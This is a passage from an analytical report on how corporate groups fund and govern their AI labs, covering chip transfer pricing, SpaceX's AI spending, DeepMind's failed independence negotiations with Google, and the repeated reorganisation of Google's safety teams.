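Two studies found little evidence of winner-picking. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales tested their theory on diversified American companies from 1980 to 1993. When a company's divisions differed more in size and prospects, more of its investment went to divisions with poor prospects, and investors valued the company less. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found in 1998 that a division's investment depended mostly on its own cash flow, and that divisions with the best prospects got no special protection when money was short elsewhere in the company.

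Other economists then found problems with the evidence. Toni Whited showed in 2001 that errors in measuring a division's prospects could produce the apparent waste. In 2004, Judith Chevalier studied pairs of companies that had merged and found the same pattern of "subsidies" between them before the merger, when neither controlled the other's budget. So at least part of the pattern came from the kind of companies that merge.

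Better data has since given winner-picking more support. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied American factories that became easier for headquarters to visit when an airline opened a new route. These factories became better places to invest, so headquarters moved money and workers to them from its other factories, and company-wide productivity rose. Headquarters took mostly from the less productive factories, as Stein would have predicted.

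There is also good evidence of lobbying. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in 2013 that division managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital. Markus Glaser, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Zacharias Sautner studied a single large group and reported the same year that its better-connected managers got more of the money when the group had a windfall.

Headquarters thus seems able to move resources to where they earn most, though personal ties also influence its decisions. The evidence is weaker for the older claim that groups routinely prop up their weakest businesses. None of these studies covered safety departments, which have no profits for headquarters to compare. A safety team would have to rely on its influence, and how many resources it gets probably depends on whether somebody close to the chief executive will argue for it.

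### What a chip-hour costs

A group that allocates chips among its divisions usually needs a transfer price, which is the price one part of the group charges another. Between divisions, this is only an entry in the accounts. Subsidiaries in different countries have to set it more carefully, because tax authorities expect them to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would pay.

Transfer prices, which companies in the same group charge each other, can make an AI lab look cheap or expensive regardless of the work it does. DeepMind's British company earned its income from other parts of Alphabet. Between 2019 and 2020, that income rose from £266 million to £826 million, and a loss of £477 million became a profit of £44 million. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the change came from more work and how much from higher prices.

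The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1956 that when a company can freely buy and sell something in a competitive market, it should use the market price internally. When one division uses a chip, the company can't rent it out, so the real cost of using it is the lost rent. If nobody outside the company wants the chip and no other team needs it, using it costs little more than the electricity.

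Suppose a safety team uses 3,000 chips all year, or 26.28 million chip-hours (3,000 chips × 8,760 hours). The table shows what the same tests would cost at different hypothetical prices.

| What the price reflects | Price per chip-hour | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for chips that would otherwise be idle | $0.10 | $2.6m |
| The group's internal price | $2 | $52.6m |
| Rent from an outside customer | $5 | $131.4m |

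Once outsiders offer $5 per chip-hour, the safety tests look two and a half times as expensive as they did at the internal price, although they use the same chips and find the same dangers. If headquarters starts charging the outside rate and the safety team's annual budget is fixed at $52.6 million, the team can afford only 1,200 chips. Tests that took four weeks would then take ten, and a product manager who was willing to wait a month may not be willing to wait more than two months.

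Suppose also that the tests save the company $100 million a year in expected losses from accidents. They are then worth running at a chip price of $2 but not at $5. At the higher price, cancelling them makes financial sense for the company, because headquarters could have rented the chips out for $131.4 million. But the $100 million includes only the harm the company would have to pay for. If the tests also prevent $500 million of expected harm to people who could never collect compensation, cancelling them is a bad decision for everyone else. Raising the price of chips to its proper level corrects the cost of the tests but still leaves most of their benefit out of the calculation.

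A low internal price doesn't necessarily help the safety team either. At $2 every other team also wants more chips, and there won't be enough. Headquarters has to ration them, and a team with a product to launch may make a more persuasive case. The surest protection is a reserve of chips that only the safety team can use, whatever the price, but headquarters can see what the reserve would earn elsewhere and may take it back.

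Outside demand for chips has one advantage for safety. It lowers the cost of delaying a model, because the company can rent out some of the chips it had set aside to run that model instead of leaving them idle. This works only if customers want chips for a few months at a time.

Safety teams at stand-alone developers can also run short of compute. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had at times been struggling for compute. That team competed for chips only with OpenAI's own products and research. In a group, sister divisions may want the chips too, and a cloud division could rent them to paying customers.

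### SpaceX

SpaceX is the best-documented case of a group that moved its money into AI. The figures below for 2023 to March 2026 come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Fortune (2026).

| Period | Capital spending on AI | Capital spending, whole group | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.5bn | $4.4bn | 10% |
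| 2024 | $5.6bn | $11.2bn | 50% |
| 2025 | $12.7bn | $20.7bn | 61% |
| January–March 2026 | $7.7bn | $10.1bn | 76% |
| April–June 2026 | $15.8bn | $18.4bn | 86% |

SpaceX's AI segment spent another $16.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. The connectivity segment, mainly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, and the space segment lost $0.7 billion. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* concludes that Starlink is "effectively subsidizing" xAI's spending.

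That is only partly right, because SpaceX restated its 2025 figures to include xAI, and before the merger no headquarters was dividing a common budget between the two companies. Chevalier found the same problem in older research on mergers.

Starlink also doesn't earn nearly enough to fund the AI segment. Before depreciation and some other costs, the connectivity segment made $7.2 billion in 2025 and spent $4.2 billion on its own satellites and equipment, which left about $3 billion. By the same measure, the AI segment lost $1.2 billion and invested $12.7 billion, so it needed about $14 billion. Starlink could have covered roughly a fifth of that, and most of the rest had to come from lenders and investors. The group's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion in the first three months of 2026. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in June, it put more AI computing capacity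 first among its planned uses of the money.

So xAI still needed to raise money after it joined a group, but its new parent could raise more. SpaceX told the same investors that it would put "execution speed, capacity expansion, and technological leadership" ahead of short-term profit margins. Musk also has a personal reason to keep building, because one block of his restricted shares vests only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centres in space on an enormous scale.

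Whether this is winner-picking or a subsidy to a weak division depends on how the investment turns out. In the second quarter of 2026, Starlink was still the only profitable segment, earning $1.7 billion in operating income while the AI unit lost $1.26 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Gerut reported that in the third quarter, AI revenue nearly tripled and SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company. That seems to favor the winner-picking theory, but part of the new revenue was rent from other AI developers.

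Anthropic, the biggest tenant, rents Colossus 1, one of xAI's two large data centres in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. Three months' rent is more than the AI segment's revenue for all of 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Anthropic's own filings, and that Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips under a contract that runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*.

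Google's contract price is about $11.50 per chip-hour, more than twice the outside rent in the worked example. At that rate, 3,000 chips bring in about $25 million a month, or $300 million a year. The price also covers other hardware, and Google may be paying extra to get the chips quickly, so an older chip would rent for less. Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how much revenue SpaceX would lose by taking chips from a customer to test Grok.

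SpaceX may not have given up anything valuable when it rented out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the data centre for Grok. Its chips were a poor match for those in the other data centres, and the connections between the sites were too slow. According to Glitchwire, a technology site, SpaceX told investors that it still had enough capacity to train and run its own models.

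Those problems would matter much less for safety tests. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips working closely together, but a team can split many tests into small jobs that run separately. Colossus 1 might therefore have been suitable for testing Grok even if it was a bad place to train it. The tests would have cost very little while the building had spare capacity, but they would cost a great deal now that Anthropic pays for it.

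SpaceX can rent its chips out, train Grok on them or use them for Starlink, and one analyst told Fortune (2026) that the AI business could therefore make money even if Grok never caught up with its rivals. If headquarters allocates resources by profit, the rental business now competes with Grok for them inside the same segment. In November 2026 SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team working on its image and video tool Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The layoffs are consistent with headquarters moving resources away from weaker projects, but SpaceX may have had other reasons, and the article doesn't link the layoffs to the rentals.

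There seems to be no public figure for how much computing power SpaceX has given to safety work, either before the rentals or since. SpaceX spent $5.1 billion on AI research and development in 2025, $3.9 billion more than the year before. It attributed the increase to the cost of chips, data centres and staff, and gave no separate amount for safety. The Future of Life Institute found no sign of a substantial safety team there, so safety work may be limited by a lack of staff rather than a lack of chips. SpaceX may have run few safety tests even before the rentals, so the evidence doesn't show that the rentals took compute away from testing.

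### Google and the advantage of steady cash

Google has had to divide its computing power for much longer, but it publishes little about how. Google DeepMind needs chips to train Gemini, Search needs them to answer queries, and Google Cloud rents them to customers. The three have no common boss below Sundar Pichai, so disputes their managers can't settle go to him. When Alphabet reports the profits of Search and Cloud, it counts the cost of developing its general-purpose models as a cost of the whole group rather than charging it to either division. This probably protects the lab from complaints about its spending, but it also means that the divisions waiting for a new Gemini model don't see what the model costs.

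Microsoft has been more open about the conflict. In January 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that revenue growth at Azure, its cloud business, would have passed 40% if Azure had received all the chips that had recently come online. Microsoft had given some of them to its own AI products and research teams instead. Investors could therefore estimate what the research had cost Azure. If safety tests used enough chips to affect the growth rate, investors would probably scrutinize them too.

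People who think a lab is better off inside a group often point to Google's cash. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* argues that the parent's income let Google DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to keep finding investors. It quotes Demis Hassabis, who led the lab at the time, as saying he felt no "immediate pressure to make ... knee-jerk decisions" about making money, for instance from advertisements. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements and expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

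This fits the evidence that companies with more cash have fewer workplace injuries. But Hassabis was talking about ways to earn money, and he had an interest in presenting the arrangement well. A rich parent company also doesn't protect a lab from competition. Google had plenty of cash in late 2022, when its managers declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT's success and rushed to release their own chatbot.

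A parent company's income can also fall. The economist Owen Lamont found that when the oil price collapsed in 1986, American oil companies cut investment in their other businesses, such as chemicals and railways, even though cheap oil had not harmed many of them. An AI lab funded by its parent's advertising revenue could face similar cuts if people started asking chatbots the questions they now type into a search engine. A stand-alone developer depends on investors, who can also lose interest, so it's hard to say which source of money is steadier over ten years.

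A parent company's money also can't buy chips that haven't been made yet. Google designs its own AI chips and has one of the largest incomes of any company, but it still paid SpaceX for what a spokesperson called "bridge capacity" to serve customers of its Gemini Enterprise service. While Google is paying a competitor for chips, any chip its safety staff use could be serving customers instead. A parent's cash removes the pressure to find investors, but the competition for chips remains and may have more effect on how much testing a lab can do.

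### UBS and the danger of cheap internal resources

Banks have seen what happens when one part of a group gets a shared resource too cheaply. The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. It explained the losses in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (April 2008).

UBS could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating. Its treasury lent the money to the investment bank at lower rates than the investment bank could have found in the market, and charged nothing extra for investments that would be hard to sell in a crisis. Traders used the money to buy mortgage securities with top credit ratings, which paid slightly more than the funding cost. For example, a desk that borrowed $10 billion internally at 5% and bought securities yielding 5.2% would report a profit of $20 million a year. If the treasury had charged 5.3% to cover the risk of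 being stuck with the securities, the same trade would have shown a loss of $10 million a year, and the desk probably would not have made it.

Bonuses made this worse. UBS acknowledged in its report that its pay system did not distinguish between profits from a trader's skill and profits from cheap funding. The desk that packaged and held these mortgage investments caused about two-thirds of the losses. In October 2008 the Swiss government had to put 6 billion francs into the bank. AIG, an American insurer, got into similar trouble through a division that relied on its parent's credit rating.

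The AI equivalent would be a product division that gets chips at $2 an hour when outsiders would pay $5. Its products look more profitable than they are, so it launches more of them, and its managers collect bonuses for profit that comes from the subsidy. If nobody charges the division for the risk that a product creates, the accounts overstate profit most for the riskiest launches. A safety team that asks for a delay then has to argue against an overstated profit.

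The comparison fails in three important ways. UBS could keep borrowing, so cheap funding made its mortgage holdings grow, but a group has a fixed number of chips in any given month, so a low price mostly creates a queue for them. Borrowed money also increased the risk at UBS directly, whereas cheap chips can be used for safety tests as easily as for new products. Finally, UBS's losses appeared in its own accounts within about a year, while much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people and might never appear in the developer's accounts.

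After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors told banks to include the risk of running short of cash in their internal prices, so that desks with hard-to-sell investments paid for that risk. A group could similarly add a fixed percentage of chips for safety tests to every training run. If the allowance were 3%, the safety team would get 3,000 chips for the duration of a run on 100,000. Because headquarters would set the allowance in chips, a rise in the market price of renting them wouldn't shrink it, and a larger model would automatically get more tests. Nobody knows whether 3% is the right figure, and a chief executive with control over the allowance could cancel it.

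## Can an AI lab inside a group be given binding independence?

A parent company's promise to its AI lab is binding only if someone the parent can't dismiss can enforce it. A chief executive can cancel a safety team's chip allowance, for example, because nobody else in the company has the right to insist on it. DeepMind's founders tried for about seven years to get a binding promise from Google but failed.

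Neither side has published the agreements, so accounts of them depend on interviews. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. The Critic notes that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis cooperated with Mallaby at length, so the details of private talks probably reflect how DeepMind's side remembers them.

### The 2014 sale

Hassabis used to tell his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that he changed his mind once large technology companies began bidding for AI researchers. At a 2012 auction, Google won Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students for $44 million. DeepMind also bid but dropped out early as the price rose.

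Hassabis and his co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, set two conditions for selling the company. The buyer could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that could do anything the human brain can. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million.

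The conditions may not have decided DeepMind's choice of buyer. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. He turned down Mark Zuckerberg, who didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. A lab that sells itself to get computing power is badly placed to enforce its conditions later, since it still depends on the buyer for that computing power.

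It is also unclear how much power the board had. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) cites a 2019 Economist report that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created. That would be an extraordinary right, but it covered a technology that didn't exist. It would not have stopped Google from selling what DeepMind built before AGI, and somebody would have had to decide when a product counted as AGI.

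### The only meeting of the safety board

The board met on 14 August 2015 at SpaceX, in a conference room next to Elon Musk's office, and never met again. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind and had tried to buy it himself. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended.

By the end of the year Musk and others had founded OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, with Hoffman among its backers. In Mallaby's account, and in Hassabis's view, the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Metz and colleagues say Musk was motivated by anger at losing DeepMind and a conviction that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, was far too relaxed about the dangers of AI.

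The board collapsed before Google had to overrule it. Few people in 2015 knew enough about advanced AI to oversee it, and many of those who did had investments or ambitions in the field. Someone with no stake in AI would have been a safer choice but might not have understood what DeepMind was describing.

### Plans for a separate DeepMind

Four days before the meeting, Google had announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders hoped the new structure would let them regain some independence. According to Mallaby, one proposal was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. If a decision needed five of the nine votes, either side would have needed to persuade at least two of the independents.

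Such a board's independence depends on the rules for removing its members. Under the Companies Act 2006, a parent that owned all of DeepMind's shares could have dismissed all nine directors, whatever the company had promised them. One way around this is for an outside trust to hold a special share that carries extra votes on any proposal to remove a director. English courts have accepted weighted votes of this kind since 1970, but Alphabet would have had to agree to create the share.

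A written contract has a similar weakness. Suppose Google had promised DeepMind never to sell the lab's models to an army. DeepMind could sue if Google broke the promise, but Google could first appoint directors to DeepMind's board who wouldn't sue. The promise would be much stronger if an outside body could enforce it in court.

The founders then made a more ambitious proposal, to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" that would no longer belong to Google in the ordinary sense. Parmy Olson, a journalist who wrote a book on DeepMind and OpenAI, described the plan to Hendrix (2024) in *The Race for AI Supremacy*. DeepMind would have become something like a non-profit, with prominent outsiders on an ethics board. The founders approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, and some agreed to serve.

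They also prepared to leave without Google's approval. Mallaby describes a plan to do so with $5 billion in outside money, of which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Judging by its 2019 accounts, DeepMind cost about £743 million (roughly $950 million) a year to run. If costs had stopped growing, Hoffman's pledge would have covered about one year and the full $5 billion about five.

By 2018 the two sides had a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal. Alphabet would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, about 23 times what Google had paid for the company. That was a huge sum for a research lab at the time, but SpaceX's capital spending on AI exceeded it in the second quarter of 2026 alone. An independent DeepMind would almost certainly have needed more money long before the ten years ended. Google would have been an obvious source, and could have demanded some of its control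 back in return.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that DeepMind's talks with Google over independence had ended without a deal, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Google argued that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the lab, according to The Verge's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. DeepMind said publicly that the two companies had explored various structures and that the lab still had "operational autonomy".

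DeepMind got a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives instead of an independent board. Suleyman, who had moved to Google, was already a member, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was due to join. Suleyman left Google within a year.

### Why Google could refuse

Google had bought all of DeepMind, including the company that held the research and the staff's employment contracts. The founders could resign and invite colleagues to follow, but they couldn't take the code, patents or unpublished results, and they would have lost access to Google's chips. In 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, which indicates how much the lab depended on its parent.

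Sundar Pichai had also made AI central to his plans for Google, which he began calling an "AI-first" company in 2016. He became Alphabet's chief executive as well in December 2019. For him, the deal meant paying $15 billion to give up control of a technology he expected every Google product to need. The LessWrong reviewer found him "a bit myopic" about AI's potential in Mallaby's account of 2017, but a chief executive who wants AI in search and email next year has good reason to keep the lab even if he doubts that AGI is near.

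Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held most of the votes at Alphabet and took AGI more seriously than Pichai did, but shareholders can't sign a contract on the company's behalf, even with a majority. To force the deal through, Page and Brin would have had to press the board to overrule Pichai, and by then they were playing little part in running the company. They gave up their executive posts in the same month that Pichai took over Alphabet. The directors also had to consider the other shareholders, who might have sued if Alphabet gave a valuable business to a quasi-charity.

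DeepMind's main leverage was therefore the threat of a mass departure. Google would have kept the research but lost many of the people who understood it. The threat was weaker than it would be today, because few people then believed that an independent lab could raise billions of dollars. The LessWrong reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have since done so, though with difficulty.

DeepMind's researchers now have better offers elsewhere, but they have mostly acted on them individually. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic in June 2026. Individual departures don't give the remaining staff any new rights. In May, some of the London staff began a campaign for union recognition, partly to regain leverage over how Google uses their work, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google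 declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service. Even if the union wins an agreement, British law presumes it is not legally enforceable unless the parties state in writing that it is.

### Was influence a good substitute?

Hassabis later said, in Mallaby's account, that safety "isn't about governance structures", and he chose to influence Google from within. He had just failed to get a governance structure, so this conclusion was convenient for him, but it may still be right.

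OpenAI provides the best evidence on whether a lab's legal independence would hold in practice. Its non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and no parent company above it, which is more than DeepMind had asked for. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors objected and employees threatened to follow him out. The board backed down within five days. DeepMind's proposed board would have faced the same problem if its staff and its funder had sided with Google.

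Staying also gave Hassabis authority he could not have gained through the talks. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, it put him in charge of both. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the merger would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems "safely and responsibly". If DeepMind had left, its safety rules would have covered only its own models, and Google Brain would presumably have kept building chatbots without them.

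But the new job also made him responsible for catching up with OpenAI. "This is wartime," he told Mallaby around the time of the merger. A lab head in that position may sincerely want more caution and still decide against it for fear of falling behind.

Others hold that influence tied to one person lasts only as long as that person keeps the post. What happened to the two sale conditions supports this view. The safety board met once. The ban on military use lasted longer, but in February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. Hassabis had co-signed the blog post that announced the 2025 change, so he may have changed his mind rather than lost an argument. Either way, nobody outside Google had to agree, whereas an independent board with a right to enforce the original condition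 would at least have had to vote on the change.

Hassabis's move to an advisory role as chairman in August 2026 is a more direct test of DeepMind's independence. Google named no new chief executive for the lab. Three engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was becoming less separate from the rest of Google, and one of them said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

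Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the leadership change matters little, because Koray Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years and may share many of its founders' concerns. But if Peers is right, Hassabis had lost much of his practical control before he gave up the title, which makes personal influence look even less durable. Hassabis may still keep considerable influence over the largest decisions, though, because he is now Alphabet's chief scientist and continues to work closely with Pichai.

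Four months is too short to judge, and there is no public evidence that Google has released a model against Hassabis's advice. The record so far suggests that he was right to doubt that a board alone would have protected DeepMind. It gives less support to his alternative, because his successor, Kavukcuoglu, has no right to the same influence and will have as much say over safety as Pichai chooses to give him.

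### Two outside panels that Google closed

Google has also tried taking outside advice without giving up any control. When DeepMind began working with British hospitals in 2016, it appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, led by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, to examine its health business and publish their findings. In its second report, in 2018, the panel pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Alphabet. That November, Google announced that it would absorb the team behind DeepMind's main hospital app, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the panel suited a British business but not a global one.

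That explanation may be innocent, but the parent took over the health business after the reviewers had been asking how independent it was. The reviewers had no contract or vote they could use to object.

The second panel was much shorter-lived. In March 2019 Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year. Its members included a behavioural economist and a philosopher of digital ethics, and its remit covered Google's subsidiaries, including DeepMind, according to Strategic Finance. Thousands of employees protested against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The council had not yet met when Google cancelled it after little more than a week, as Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

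Outsiders on such panels have incentives of their own. Musk and Hoffman went on to back a competitor. The 2019 council included the head of a drone company, who might have had a commercial interest in Google's policy on military work. An academic may want research funding or enjoy being consulted by a famous company, and a campaigner may care more about publicity than about the decision. These are good reasons to choose members carefully and make them disclose their interests, but weaker reasons to leave the decision to Google's executives, who have far more money at stake.

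Meta's Oversight Board suggests that a group can give outsiders real but narrow power. Meta set the board up in 2020 to review its decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and promised to obey its rulings on individual posts unless they would break the law. The board's advice on wider policy isn't binding. A ruling on one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas a ruling against a new AI model could cost it billions of dollars, so it is doubtful that any parent company would offer the same terms for model releases. But the trust solves one problem that the DeepMind Health panel had, since Meta can't silence the board by withdrawing that money.

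### What Waymo gained from outside investors

Alphabet has given Waymo, another of its technology businesses, more formal separation than DeepMind ever got. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company under Alphabet in 2016. It has its own board and chief executives. In March 2020 it raised $2.25 billion in its first round with outside investors, including the private equity firm Silver Lake and Canada's public pension fund. In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, mostly from Alphabet, which still controls it.

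Waymo gained a second source of money and its own share price, which lets it reward staff for Waymo's success rather than Google's. It also gained outside shareholders, who could sue if Alphabet ordered Waymo to give its software to Google for nothing. Nobody could have brought such a case for DeepMind, because Google owned all of it.

These rights protect the investors' money, so they help safety only when an unsafe decision would also hurt the investors financially. Waymo's investors have good reason to fear a fatal crash that could take its cars off the road, because Waymo has no other business. They would have much less reason to object if Alphabet wanted to launch in a new city early and the extra risk fell mainly on pedestrians. Outside investors in an AI lab might push for a faster release than the parent wanted. To protect safety itself, a lab would need a shareholder or trustee whose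 stated duty was safety and whose consent the parent needed for certain decisions.

Separating Waymo was easier for Alphabet than separating Google DeepMind would be, because Google's other products depend on Gemini but not on self-driving cars. Since the 2023 merger, Google DeepMind has also contained most of the former Google Brain. Separating it now would mean deciding who owns the models, who gets the chips and what Google would pay for access, all of which would be harder to settle than in 2018.

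## Where in the group should the safety staff report?

A parent company that refuses its AI lab legal independence still has to decide where to put the people who test the models. They can work inside the lab, under the executive in charge of building the models, or at headquarters, under someone who isn't responsible for releasing them. Google has tried both and moved its safety staff several times since 2022.

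### Access and independence

Testers inside the lab see a model while it is still in training. They learn early if a new version has become unexpectedly good at chemistry, they can ask for a copy without its safeguards, and researchers who know them are more likely to fix the problems they find. But their pay and promotion are usually decided by the same person who promised the model by a certain date. If a tester has been punished for delaying a launch, others may become less careful without being told to.

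Testers at headquarters don't share the lab's deadlines, but they depend on the lab for access, and it may send them a finished model only a week before release. They also take on the aims of the department they join. If they report to the legal department, their boss may worry that a plaintiff will use a written warning against the company in court. A boss in the lobbying department may be telling legislators that a law on dangerous models is unnecessary, and would find a report of serious danger awkward. However, lobbyists also need regulators to believe the company, which is easier if its tests are good.

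Suppose testers inside the lab notice 90% of dangerous flaws, but managers act on only half of their warnings. The company then deals with 45% of the flaws. If the testers move to headquarters, where they notice only 60% but managers act on 80% of their warnings, the company deals with 48%, which is hardly better. If the lab then becomes less helpful and the testers notice only 40%, the figure falls to 32%. A team with the lab's access and headquarters' influence would raise it to 72%.

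A company can try to get both by having testers work in the lab while someone outside it hires them and sets their pay. Many banks do this with the risk officers on their trading floors, who belong to the second of the three lines. The outside manager still has to understand the work well enough to notice when the lab is gradually pressuring the testers to give in.

### Google's moves from 2022 to 2024

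Google set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The team reviewed projects against the company's new AI principles. In 2022 Google moved it to the compliance office of its global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Google said this would give "more centralized governance" across its products. Dave (2024) reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that some members feared they would end up protecting Google rather than its users.

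The team had some influence. It carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023 and at various times stopped the release of image generators and of voice software that people could have used for deepfakes. Dave gives no dates for those decisions, so they don't show whether the team became more lenient after 2022. But its reviews were optional for most product teams, whereas privacy reviews were compulsory. And when Google launched Gemini, its most advanced model, in December 2023, a council inside Google DeepMind handled the ethical review, and the headquarters team had no formal role in checking the model.

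The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left her post in January 2024, and Google split the staff of about 30. Most went to Trust and Safety, a larger department that fights abuse of Google's services and is part of global affairs.

Three months later, Google moved other safety staff in the opposite direction. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that responsible AI teams from Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Gemini had recently embarrassed the company by producing absurd historical pictures, such as racially diverse Nazi soldiers. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) writes that Hassabis demanded more control after that failure and got it. If so, Google may have moved the safety staff partly because DeepMind was gaining power, and not only to put them near the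 models.

| Date | Who moved | New home | Google's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Compliance office, global affairs | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | About 90% of that team | Trust and Safety, global affairs | To strengthen and extend its work |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to the models |
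| September 2026 | AI responsibility team of about 90 | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

### The reorganisation of August 2026

The latest move came when Google was behind its competitors. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). In May, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, within a month. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, as Nolan reported.

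Google had also said it would spend up to $205 billion in 2026 on data centres and other investments to support AI. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) says this spending puts pressure on Koray Kavukcuoglu to show results quickly. It also reports that the split between London and California had slowed decisions, which gave Google a practical reason to put its AI leaders in one place.

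When Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis on 5 August, Pichai told staff they had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". Neither of the notes that Pichai and Hassabis sent that day mentioned safety testing.

Safety tests don't seem to have caused the delays. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to give coding enough priority. But testers do much of their work when a model is nearly finished, so their time is the easiest to cut when the model is late. Google arguably has less need to hurry than its rivals. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, said Google could do very well without one of the best models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on having one. Even so, one engineer at the lab described working 60-hour weeks to catch up.

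### The September move

In late August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs. According to Drecksler's (2026) summary of the report, the 90-person team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

Some staff objected that the move would make their research less independent and give them less contact with the people developing Gemini, so they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds a concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

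Google answered that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". In 2024 it had argued for moving staff closer to the models, but it was now moving staff away from them so that the teams could be together. Both can be good reasons to move staff. Several small safety teams may well duplicate work, and global affairs already contained Trust and Safety, which tests Google's products. But Google has not explained why being near the models had become less important.

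The staff also had career reasons to object, since a job in a policy department may look worse to a future employer than one at DeepMind, one of the most prestigious research labs in the world. Still, they know better than anyone how much they rely on conversations with the Gemini developers.

Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that safety teams covering model behaviour, privacy and security would stay in the lab, and that the responsibility team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing power. The article is an unsigned summary, so these details need some caution.

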